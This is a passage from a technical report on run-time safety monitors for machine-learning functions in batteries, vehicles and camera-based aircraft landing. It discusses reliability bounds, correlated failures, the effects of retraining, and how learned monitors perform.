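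### Why a battery is a favourable case

Voltage and temperature are closely tied to the harm, so a monitor that reads them can detect that a battery is approaching a dangerous condition without repeating the network's difficult calculation. The warehouse cart's camera system has no comparable measurement to monitor. To catch a distant worker whom the network missed, a monitor would have to establish that something is in the way, which is a large part of the network's task.

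The monitor also has more time to act than the 1.5 seconds available in the cart example. A charger that fills a battery in an hour adds less than 2 percent of its capacity per minute, so a monitor that checks the voltage every second has many chances to act before the battery is seriously overcharged, provided its voltage reading is still correct.

Finally, stopping the charger puts a parked car in a safe state. A false alarm may leave the owner with a half-full battery in the morning, which is annoying but seldom dangerous, so the designers can set the voltage limit cautiously. ISO 26262 suits such functions well. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) observes that the standard tacitly assumes a vehicle becomes safe when a faulty function switches off, and that this assumption fails for automated vehicles, which have to keep operating.

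Even the battery loses some of this advantage once the car is moving. An electric car also charges its battery when it brakes with its motor, so if a monitor stops the charging on a long descent, the friction brakes have to do more of the braking. If the estimate is too high and the cells are close to deep discharge, disconnecting the battery protects them but cuts drive power, possibly in the fast lane of a motorway. A monitor for that failure would have to reduce power gradually and warn the driver early enough to pull over.

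## How much credit a monitor can be given: a theorem and a simulated car

The battery study gives no miss probability for its monitor. A team that estimates one by testing the network and the monitor separately and multiplying their failure rates can get a figure that is too low. In the cart example, the true figure was fifty times higher than that product because of a shared cause such as darkness. Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1980s, mostly for pairs of ordinary programs, and have found one kind of monitor for which a team can multiply the rates.

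### Why separately developed programs fail together

In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write the same missile-launch decision program without communicating. When run on a million random inputs, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the programmers. They obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 of the million inputs, but this happened on 429. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

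Redundancy still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs, and a group of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131. But if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, the average for a group of three would have been below one.

Eckhardt and Lee had already proposed an explanation in 1985, which is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended their model to programs that teams develop by different methods. Applied to a function and its monitor, the result is

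**P(both fail) = P(function fails) × P(monitor fails) + covariance**

The covariance is positive if inputs that are difficult for the function also tend to be difficult for the monitor, zero if the two difficulties are unrelated, and negative if the monitor tends to do better on inputs that are difficult for the function.

Suppose one in ten of the warehouse cart's demands occurs in dim light. The designers can choose between a monitor that uses a camera and one that uses a laser scanner, which bright sunlight slightly disturbs. The table gives made-up failure rates per 1,000 demands:

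| | Bright light (90% of demands) | Dim light (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Camera monitor | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Laser monitor | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |

Multiplying the averages gives 3.6 joint failures per million demands for either monitor. If failures are independent within each kind of light, the true figure is 10.9 with the camera monitor and 2.8 with the laser monitor. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, measures departure from independence by a ratio, which here amounts to the true figure divided by 3.6. The ratio is about 3 for the camera and 0.8 for the laser. Tests of each component alone would not distinguish the two monitors, because their averages are identical.

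A team could calculate the covariance if it knew how difficult every kind of input was for both components. Teams rarely know this, and for a learned function they may not even know which features make an input difficult.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to avoid the covariance. Their work came from the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that they were all correct. The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults.

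They call a component "perfect" if it will never fail, however long it operates. (They leave out worn-out hardware, which engineers can add separately.) The assessor does not have to be certain that the second component is perfect, but only to give a probability that it is not. Let pA be the probability that the first component, A, fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the second component, B, is imperfect. The derivation has three steps:

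1. The system fails only if A fails and B also fails. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and is equally true on every demand. Once pA is known, learning that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

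The result is

**P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB**

The third step would not work if it used B's failure instead of its imperfection. If a camera monitor fails on a demand, the aisle is probably dark, so the detector is more likely to fail too. But a fault in the monitor's code is present whether the aisle is bright or dark, so its presence does not make a dark aisle more likely.

If the cart's detector fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 percent chance that its monitor is imperfect, harm follows at most once in 100,000 demands. The proof does not depend on how A (here, the detector) works, which makes it attractive for learned functions. Testers can estimate pA, the probability that A fails on a demand, by sampling, which Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible down to about 1 in 10,000.

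The 1 percent is the chance that the monitor is faulty, not the share of failures it misses. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains such a probability by imagining an urn that holds every program a given development process could produce. Building the monitor is like drawing one program from the urn, and pB is the chance of drawing a faulty one. Over a million demands, the bound allows an average of 10 harms, which combines a 99 percent chance of no harm with a 1 percent chance of up to 1,000. If a company installs the same monitor in every cart, these chances apply once to the whole fleet, not separately to each cart.

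### What the assessor does not know

The proof treats pA and pB as known numbers, but an assessor has only estimates of them, and a reason to doubt one can also be a reason to doubt the other. If the detector does badly in tests, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would make the monitor more likely to be wrong too.

For example, an assessor might consider two situations equally likely. In the better one, the detector fails 0.5 times in 1,000 demands and the monitor has a 0.5 percent chance of being imperfect. In the worse one, both figures are three times as high. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 percent, but the bound rises from 10 to 12.5 failures per million demands.

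Littlewood and Rushby suggest collecting all such worries in one number, C, the probability that something common to both components defeats them. This could be a misread requirement or a shared part. They assume that the system then always fails, so the bound becomes

**P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB**

where pA and pB are now the assessor's average estimates if no such common problem exists. They propose 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for C. With the figures for the cart, the total is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C.

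Improving the components soon stops lowering the total by much. If pA and pB were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that this could mean either that people should distrust claims of extreme reliability or that the method is too crude to assess such claims.

Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a rule that does not need C: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 percent confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 percent confident that pB is below the same figure, can be 85 percent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. The rule places no limit on the failure rate within the remaining 15 percent of doubt, so a team cannot use it to calculate an average rate of harm.

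The value of pB is also hard to justify. Littlewood and Rushby regard 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 as credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed component, but they concede that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. A single failure in the final tests refutes the claim of perfection. Passing them is only limited evidence for it, because a component with a tiny failure rate would probably pass too. Zhao and colleagues report that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an endless series of successful tests would not raise confidence in perfection.

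They therefore propose a weaker claim, that the monitor is "quasi-perfect", meaning that it fails so rarely that it will probably never do so in service. If ε is the highest failure rate that still counts as quasi-perfect, and pB is now the probability that the monitor does not meet it, the bound is

**P(system fails on a demand) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB**

For a reactor that needs an emergency shutdown twice a year for 50 years, an ε of about 1 in 10,000 gives 99 percent confidence that the monitor will never fail. A fleet of carts that meets a million demands would need an ε of about 1 in 100 million for the same confidence, which testing could hardly establish.

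### When a monitor acts and should not

The only failure considered so far is a monitor not acting when it should. Adding a monitor also creates the risk that it will act unnecessarily. Such false alarms matter little when a monitor stops a battery charger, but they matter a great deal when it brakes an aircraft.

Littlewood and Rushby give an example from American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, in May 1997. A monitor checked whether the data on one of the aircraft's buses were plausible, and treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign that the bus had failed. But the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

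Designers who try to prevent false alarms can disable a monitor they need. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer controlling the pumps could no longer send commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Uber's engineers suppressed emergency braking for a similar reason.

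For false alarms, too, they multiply the probability that the monitor is imperfect by how often an imperfect one would raise a false alarm, then add the contribution of shared parts. If a false alarm is dangerous, the probability that the monitor is imperfect may have to be as low as one in a million. It can be higher if testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

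### Correct code with the wrong rule

The monitor on Flight 903 worked as its designers had specified, so proving its code correct would not have helped. The fault was in the specified rule, which was to treat a high roll rate as evidence of a broken bus. Littlewood and Rushby argue that perfection is the wrong standard for such a rule. A rule is a model of the world that works better at some times than at others, so a team has to measure its reliability.

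They recommend taking the rule from the safety case for the whole system, not from the component's requirements. For the A340, they would have monitored how fuel was distributed among the tanks. A check for uneven distribution would have triggered a warning earlier in the flight and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

A claim that a learned function's monitor is possibly perfect therefore needs support for the code, the rule and the sensors. The battery monitor does well on the first two, because a team could prove its few lines of code correct and a high voltage is a reliable sign of overcharging.

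The sensor could be the weak point if the function and the monitor share it. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for such shared parts. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Together these contribute one failure in a million hours. If both rely on a voltage sensor that freezes once in 100,000 hours, and a freeze defeats both, the sensor contributes ten times as much. Further work on the monitor's code would then barely lower the total failure rate, so adding a second sensor would be more useful.

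A team could claim possible perfection for the logic of the cart's bumper, but hardly for a monitor that has to recognise a worker at a distance. Bloomfield and Rushby write that monitors for self-driving cars and similar systems that perceive their surroundings are difficult to build without machine learning. If the monitor is learned, nobody can examine it closely enough to call it possibly perfect.

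Another advantage of a perfect monitor is that retraining the function does not change pB, because the monitor catches every dangerous failure of the function. Most real monitors catch only some failures, and the share they catch depends on which failures the function produces.

### A safer controller in a less safe car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether training a neural network could make its monitor less effective. In the driving simulator CARLA, the network drove a car through a city at up to 50 km/h. It learned by trial and error, and the researchers saved five versions at successive stages of its training. The monitor was conventional code that used lidar, a sensor the network did not use. It tracked objects ahead and braked if the car came too close to one.

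Each version drove 2,400 trips without the monitor, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. A trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the recorded actions and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash. They measured the monitor's miss probability directly, as the share of crashes it failed to prevent.

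The results with twice the normal number of vehicles were as follows:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Miss probability | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 29% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 25% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 29% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 27% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 40% | 0.20 |

After training from stage 2 to stage 5, the network crashed 26 percent less often without the monitor but 18 percent more often with it, because the monitor's probability of missing a failure had risen by more than half.

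Part of the explanation is that the network learned to avoid crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. If a monitor catches 75 of every 100 failures and retraining removes 50 of those 75, the monitor then misses 25 of the remaining 50. Its miss probability has doubled, but the number of crashes has not changed. For the car to become less safe, the network must also have produced more failures that the monitor cannot handle, and these rose from 0.17 to 0.20 per kilometre between stages 2 and 5.

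A team that measured the miss probability at stage 2 and applied it to stage 5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four traffic levels, well below the actual 0.174.

Terrosi and colleagues give no margins of error, and in normal traffic the car with the monitor crashed only 4 percent more often at stage 5 than at stage 2, which could be chance. But it crashed more often at stage 5 than at stage 2 at all four traffic levels. The monitor also reduced crashes for every version of the network, and the car was safer at stage 5 than at stage 1.

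The simulated car was far worse than any real product, since even the best version crashed about once every two to three kilometres without the monitor. The replay method also prevented false alarms from causing accidents. The researchers therefore present the result as proof that the effect can occur, and do not estimate how common it is in real cars. This proof is enough to rule out a safety case that simply assumes the miss probability will stay the same.

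### What to recheck after a change

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that a team has to assess the function and the monitor together every time the function changes. Retraining therefore makes a monitor's miss probability out of date until the team measures it again, so any record of that figure should identify the trained version of the function used in the measurement.

The team needs to test the monitor on failures of the new version. Replaying a stored collection of old failures takes less effort, but it only shows that the monitor still catches the old version's failures. New failures become harder to collect as the function improves. Collecting 100 failures from the cart's detector took about 100,000 demands, and it would take about a million with a detector that failed a tenth as often.

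Other changes can also invalidate a monitor. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, simulated a small vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten obstacles. A learned controller drove it, and a monitor corrected any command that would leave too little room to brake. The monitor calculated the braking distance as

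**braking distance = mass × speed² ÷ (2 × braking force)**

The researchers then changed the vehicle's mass or braking force without updating the monitor. This led to collisions, mostly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. At a quarter of the original braking force, for example, the vehicle needs four times the distance to stop that the monitor allows for. When the researchers gave the monitor the correct values, there were no collisions in any configuration they tested.

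The vehicle was very simple and its simulated sensors had no noise, but the same could happen to a warehouse cart with worn brakes or heavier pallets. The record should therefore also state the physical values the monitor relies on, so that a mechanic who fits different brakes can see that the monitor needs an update. With weak brakes, the updated monitor intervened more often, so a correct update can make the vehicle less useful.

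### Simplex and a monitor that uses learned outputs

The monitors discussed so far mostly block an output or stop the machine. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, a complex controller runs the system while the system stays within safe limits. When the system approaches a limit, a switch transfers control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. This suits machines such as aircraft, which cannot simply switch off.

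Sha and others later applied the idea to obstacle detection in a design called Perception Simplex. A neural network drives the car, while a conventional program looks for obstacles in the lidar data and stops the car if it detects one that the network missed. The designers proved that the program will detect an obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, for example, the program would be certain to detect an obstacle 0.7 metres tall from 50 metres away. The designers can then calculate the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time.

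The program does not know where the lanes are, so it also brakes for harmless obstacles beside the car's path. The network could supply this information, but designers normally keep learned outputs out of a monitor because an error in them could disable it. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, set out conditions under which they consider this safe. Whether the monitor may use a learned output depends on how that output is related to the function being monitored, which here is the network's obstacle detection:

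| Relation to obstacle detection | Example | May the monitor use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither depends on the other's output | Lane detection | Yes |
| Obstacle detection depends on it | A step that prepares the sensor data | No, because one error could defeat both the network and the monitor |
| It depends on obstacle detection | Route planning | Excluded, because it would create a loop that the proof does not cover |

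The proof covers cases in which obstacle detection fails but lane detection works, so the monitor has correct lane information and still catches the missed obstacle. The design also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary, although the guarantee still holds for obstacles moving away.

When the monitor rejects a planned action, it can also send the network the obstacle's location and request a new plan. The car follows the new plan only if the monitor verifies that it is safe, and otherwise brakes.

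Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane information in the CARLA simulator, with ten runs of each design in each test. They made the network overlook a stationary obstacle by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed every time with the network alone and always stopped with either Simplex design. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car never crashed, but it completed only 10 percent of its trips with Perception Simplex, which braked to a halt, and 70 percent with the new design. In a separate simulator, where the network could make a new plan, the car completed 29 of 39 trips past an obstacle in its own lane.

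These tests show that the new design makes fewer unnecessary stops, but they do not cover the case that matters most for its safety, in which the network gets both the obstacle and the lane wrong. Bansal and colleagues give formulas for that case. Suppose a lane error alone leads to an accident 10 percent of the time, an obstacle that neither the network nor a monitor catches does so 90 percent of the time, and a lane error has a 50 percent chance of making the monitor dismiss an obstacle in the car's path. When both errors occur, the probability of an accident is 10 percent with Perception Simplex, about 50 percent with the new design and 91 percent with no monitor.

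Bansal and colleagues call the additional risk marginal and point out that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails. The risk is marginal only if the two errors rarely coincide. Their conditions require that neither function uses the other's output, which is a weaker requirement than independent failure. In their test car, a single network detects both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or heavy rain could easily cause both errors at once. The study does not measure this tendency to fail together, which is the positive covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula.

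The lane information also makes the monitor depend on training. A team that uses Perception Simplex can retrain the network without affecting the proof that the lidar program will detect an obstacle if the car keeps to the speed limit. With the new design, the team has to recheck lane detection after each retraining, particularly in scenes where the network misses an obstacle.

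## Landing by camera: when the check also needs machine learning

Perception Simplex can check a neural network with conventional code because lidar measures the distance to an obstacle directly, but no sensor directly measures where a runway lies in a camera image. When a neural network uses camera images to guide an aircraft to a runway, a conventional program can test whether the resulting position is plausible, but some errors pass every such test. Researchers have therefore built monitors that also learn from data.

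### From an image to a position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design with three stages. A neural network draws a box around the runway. The system crops the image to that box, and a second network locates points such as the runway's four corners. A conventional program can then calculate the aircraft's position from where those points appear in the image.

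The calculation has eight measurements, two coordinates for each corner, and six unknowns: the aircraft's position in three dimensions and its three angles. The program starts from a guess, predicts where the corners would appear, and adjusts the guess to minimise

**the sum over all corners of (distance between located and predicted corner ÷ expected error)²**

In some designs, the network estimates the expected errors as well as the corners.

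Small errors matter because a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) states that an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight. The paper's network had a median error of 1.9 pixels on test images.

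### Conventional checks and the errors that pass them

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with another position source | A position far from the true one, including the wrong runway | Errors too small for the other source to reveal; all errors when that source is unavailable |
| Geometric consistency | One misplaced corner | Four corners that fit a wrong position |
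| Limit on change between images | A sudden jump | An error present from the first image, or one that grows slowly |

Satellite navigation, the obvious second source, may be unavailable when the aircraft most depends on the camera, because one reason to land by camera is that satellite signals may be jammed or missing. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes feeding the position estimated from the camera into a Kalman filter, which combines several sensors with a prediction of the aircraft's motion. A check should compare the sources before this step, because the combined position already contains some of the camera's error.

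A limit on how far the calculated position may move between images is simple to program. At 70 metres per second and ten images per second, an aircraft moves 7 metres from one image to the next, so a jump of 200 metres must be wrong. But ordinary pixel errors move the calculated position by much more than 7 metres, so the limit has to be well above that.

The geometric check is the most studied. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts it from satellite receivers, which use extra satellites to detect a faulty one. The program finds the aircraft position that best fits the runway corners located by the network, then measures how far those corners are from where that position predicts they should be. If the distances are too large for the expected errors, it rejects the measurement. In one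 example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The program uses the runway's true length, and no aircraft position fits a runway that short. When the researchers introduced the same error throughout their validation images, the results were clearly separate from the normal ones.

This was an artificial fault of a single type. The check also has two weaknesses. It relies on the network's own estimate of its errors, so a network that overstates them makes the check more lenient. It also works less well when the corners' errors are correlated, and Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail completely if the correlation is perfect. If the network locates all four corners on a parallel runway of the same size, the corners fit together perfectly and the aircraft lines up with the wrong runway. About 64 percent of the images in the LARD 2.0 dataset come from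 airports with parallel runways. In their 2026 study, Valentin and colleagues painted a coloured mark on such images to indicate which runway the network should use.

In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) calculated how large an error could remain after the check has passed. With four corners and six unknowns, they can guarantee detection only for faults in a single corner, because some combinations of two wrong corners fit another position exactly. In a simulated approach 2 kilometres from the runway, the bound was over 700 metres along the flight path and between 24 and 52 metres for height and sideways position. The runway was 50 metres wide, so a sideways error of that size could put the aircraft at or beyond its edge.

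When another instrument supplied the aircraft's angles, the bounds fell to less than 140 metres along the path, about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres in height. More points also help. At 1 kilometre, going from 4 points to 20 reduced the bound along the path from over 400 metres to about 32.

These bounds assume that each corner has a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 and that corners fail independently. Satellite operators have years of fault records, but Bruvik and colleagues note that no comparable record exists for neural networks. The independence assumption matters more than the rate. At least one of the four corners is wrong about 4 times in 10,000. If a second corner were also wrong in a tenth of those cases, faults outside the guarantee would occur 4 times in 100,000, four times the total risk the calculation allows.

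### Three kinds of run-time monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by the threat they address and builds one of each kind for the network that draws the box around the runway.

The operating-domain monitor is a conventional check that compares the aircraft's position and angles, which would come from other sensors, with fixed limits. For example, the aircraft must be within 3 nautical miles of the runway and on a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees. The monitor covers only what the sensors measure. The domain also excludes fog, but the monitor cannot enforce that condition because the dataset has no weather records.

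An unusual-input monitor, or out-of-distribution detector, checks for images unlike those in the training set. Dario and colleagues calculate each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edges. They model how each property varies across the training images and set limits that exclude the extremes, such as the outermost 1 percent. If any property of an image is outside its limits, the monitor rejects the image before the network processes it.

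A failure-predicting monitor, or out-of-model-scope detector, uses signals from inside the network or its output to predict whether the network is wrong. The monitor in the study records the values in the layer just before the output whenever the network correctly detects a runway in a training image. It groups similar sets of values and stores the range of each value within each group. Each group's ranges define a box in many dimensions. In use, the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

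Limits on change between images belong to this third kind in the scheme, but the researchers did not test any.

### The 2021 benchmark

Early results for learned monitors were poor. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets made from photographs of traffic signs and everyday objects. The researchers added noise, snow, fog, deliberate attacks and kinds of object the classifier had never seen. One monitor tried to reconstruct the image, one used boxes like those just described, and one used the classifier's confidence.

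The researchers concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. They scored each monitor from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (random) to 1 (always right), and most of the published scores were near zero. The exceptions were hard to predict. The reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow and −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. On ordinary traffic signs, the classifier alone scored 0.96, and adding any of the monitors lowered the score to between 0.50 and 0.64 because the monitors rejected so many correct answers.

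The classifier was a small, old design, and the main scores measured whether a monitor recognised unusual images, not whether it recognised wrong answers. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a network can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one, so researchers should judge monitors by the wrong predictions they catch.

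### What the 2026 monitors caught

Dario and colleagues score their monitors this way. They used the first version of LARD, a dataset of approach images generated mainly from Google Earth. They discarded the training images outside the operating domain, which left 7,868 of 12,212. They trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and kept 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of another 79 runways.

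They counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway, or if the area shared by its box and the correct one was less than 70 percent of the area the two boxes covered together. This threshold is strict, and some of the "wrong" boxes might still have been good enough for the next stage.

The table converts their results to numbers per 1,000 images, of which the network got 202 wrong and 798 right. For comparison, the last column, calculated from their figures, gives the number of wrong outputs that a monitor would reject if it picked the same number of images at random.

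| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs rejected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| Unusual input | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Failure-predicting | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

Together the monitors catch nearly half of the wrong outputs, for a miss probability of 52 percent. But they reject 41 percent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 82 wrong outputs, compared with the monitors' 97. Only the failure-predicting monitor did much better than random rejection. The small advantages of the other two could be luck.

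Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement one another because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since three unrelated random monitors would show the same pattern. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the operating-domain monitor. Many test images show an aircraft outside the permitted approach path, where the network often still works, but a real aircraft on a stable approach would rarely be there.

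A second experiment tested the monitors on degraded copies of the same images, with three strengths each of brightness change, fog, noise and two types of blur. These results, again calculated from the published figures, show how much the miss probability depends on the conditions:

| Condition | Network wrong | Unusual-input monitor misses | Unusual-input monitor rejects right outputs | Failure-predicting monitor misses |
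|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest noise | 82% | 0% | 100% | 94% |
| Strongest fog | 29% | 4% | 94% | 73% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 85% | 22% | 84% |

In strong noise or fog, the unusual-input monitor rejects almost all camera images. That is reasonable for fog, which the operating domain excludes. Frosted blur barely changes the four properties the monitor measures, so the monitor misses most of the resulting failures.

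The failure-predicting monitor did worst in the strongest noise, where the network also did worst. It missed 94 percent of the failures there, compared with 80 percent on ordinary images. This is probably because the monitor examines the values behind each detected runway, so it may have nothing to examine when the network fails to detect the runway at all.

### What false alarms cost during an approach

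With all three monitors, the system rejects 39 percent of the images that the network gets right. Dario and colleagues call the availability too low for safety-critical use, but they scored images one at a time and did not assess how the rejections would affect a landing.

At 70 metres per second, an aircraft takes about 82 seconds to fly from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the runway. At ten images per second, its camera takes roughly 820 images. If the false alarms were spread at random, the aircraft could usually rely on its motion sensors between accepted images. Ten rejections in a row, or one second without an accepted image, would happen in about 4 percent of approaches. But the images in an approach show the same runway in the same light, so the false alarms probably cluster. In the extreme case, the monitors would reject every image in 39 percent of the approaches that the network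 could have handled, and none in the rest.

The crew then has to use another navigation source or abandon the landing and go around. A go-around uses time and fuel, and the next attempt may fail in the same way because the runway and the light have not changed. The crew also needs time to respond, and an alarm 280 metres before the runway leaves them 4 seconds before the aircraft reaches it.

Bruvik and colleagues set their geometric check to raise a false alarm at most once in 100,000 measurements. That rate holds only if the network's errors follow the assumed pattern, but it indicates how far the learned monitors fall short of what a landing system might need.

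### A monitor inside the network

Some later results look much better. In a 2026 study, Valentin and colleagues trained a network that divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. They broke these descriptions down into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as relevant to the task if it appeared about equally often in images from four different sources, as runway edges did, and as style if it was concentrated in some sources, as the colours of one satellite provider were. About 82 percent of the network's reliance was on the relevant patterns.

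The monitor checks which of 34 selected patterns are present. Its AUROC was 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen image with a runway scores higher than a randomly chosen image without one 96 percent of the time. This addresses a gap in practice, since EASA's guidance calls for monitoring a model's internal representation of the situation as well as its input and output.

However, the failures in this test were easy to define. The test used images cropped so that all four corners were outside the frame, which made the task impossible. The result shows that the monitor can usually detect when there is no runway to locate, but not that it would detect a corner placed five pixels from its true position. That error could be more dangerous because the output looks normal.

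The source of the test images also limits what we can conclude from these studies. Bougacha and colleagues trained runway detectors on images from five generators and found that one trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other generators. Dario and colleagues left out the real photographs in their dataset, so their miss probabilities may not hold for a real camera.

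### Whether a learned monitor counts as a check

A learned monitor can meet the definition of a check, since it can detect a wrong output and trigger a safe response. The miss-probability formula does not require the check to be conventional. If there is no second position source, a learned monitor may be the only automatic check available for errors such as mistaking a shadow for a runway edge.

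Measuring the miss probability is feasible while the network still fails often. The 2,212 test images contained about 447 failures, enough to estimate the miss probability of 52 percent to within about 5 percentage points if the failures were independent. They probably were not, because the set had about 28 images of each runway. A monitor may also have an easier task than the network, since deciding whether an image contains a runway is easier than locating the runway's corners to within two pixels.

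The main objection to the box monitor is that it may fail together with the function it checks. It takes its limits from the network's training images and reads values the network calculates, so one disturbance can make both fail, as the noise test suggests. MIL-STD-882E gives credit for independent mechanisms, and this monitor would hardly qualify as one.

Sharing training data is not always a weakness, because an unusual-input monitor needs the network's training set to reject inputs that the set lacks. If every training image shows a dry runway, the monitor may correctly reject an image of a wet one. But if the labels put the runway's corners in the wrong place, the network learns the error and the monitor treats the same images as normal.

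Developers also have to test a learned monitor separately, because it has its own training data, error rate and untested conditions. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, train a second neural network to judge when a road-sign classifier is unreliable. They add haze and blur to photographs in many combinations and measure the classifier's accuracy on each combination. When accuracy is above 70 percent, the car drives normally. Between 40 and 70 percent it slows down, and below 40 percent it hands over to a person or stops. The monitor learns to recognise these three levels from an image. Every image with the same degradation gets the same label, so the monitor learns which conditions are bad and not which signs the classifier has misread.

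A weak monitor can still be useful if the system does not depend on it alone. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) combines a monitor's output on road-sign images with speed, distance and sensor quality to estimate the risk to a line of automated vehicles. A landing system could similarly give the camera less weight when the monitor rejects an image. To set that weight, the team would still have to know how often the monitor is wrong.

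The objections justify limiting the credit for a learned monitor, but not refusing it. The record should treat the monitor as a second machine-learning function with its own data, weaknesses and success rate. The designers should still document the network it monitors. The record should state the monitor's miss probability separately for each condition and, as with a conventional monitor, for each trained version of the network. For untested conditions, it is cautious to assume a miss probability of 1.

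By this standard, the 2026 experiment supports a modest claim about single synthetic images in clear weather. To claim credit for real landings, a team would have to test complete approaches with real cameras and count how often the system gave a dangerously wrong position without rejecting it.

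## A pedestrian-braking system that needs a safety case for its neural network

When a learned monitor adds little to the safety argument and nothing else can catch a network's errors, designers have to argue that the network itself is safe enough. Emergency braking for pedestrians comes close to this situation. At 70 km/h, a driver who needs 3 seconds to react travels 58 metres before touching the brake. Radar can detect an object in the road in time, but it is poor at telling a person from a traffic cone, and braking hard for every radar echo would cause other accidents. A neural network recognises pedestrians better than any conventional program that could check it.

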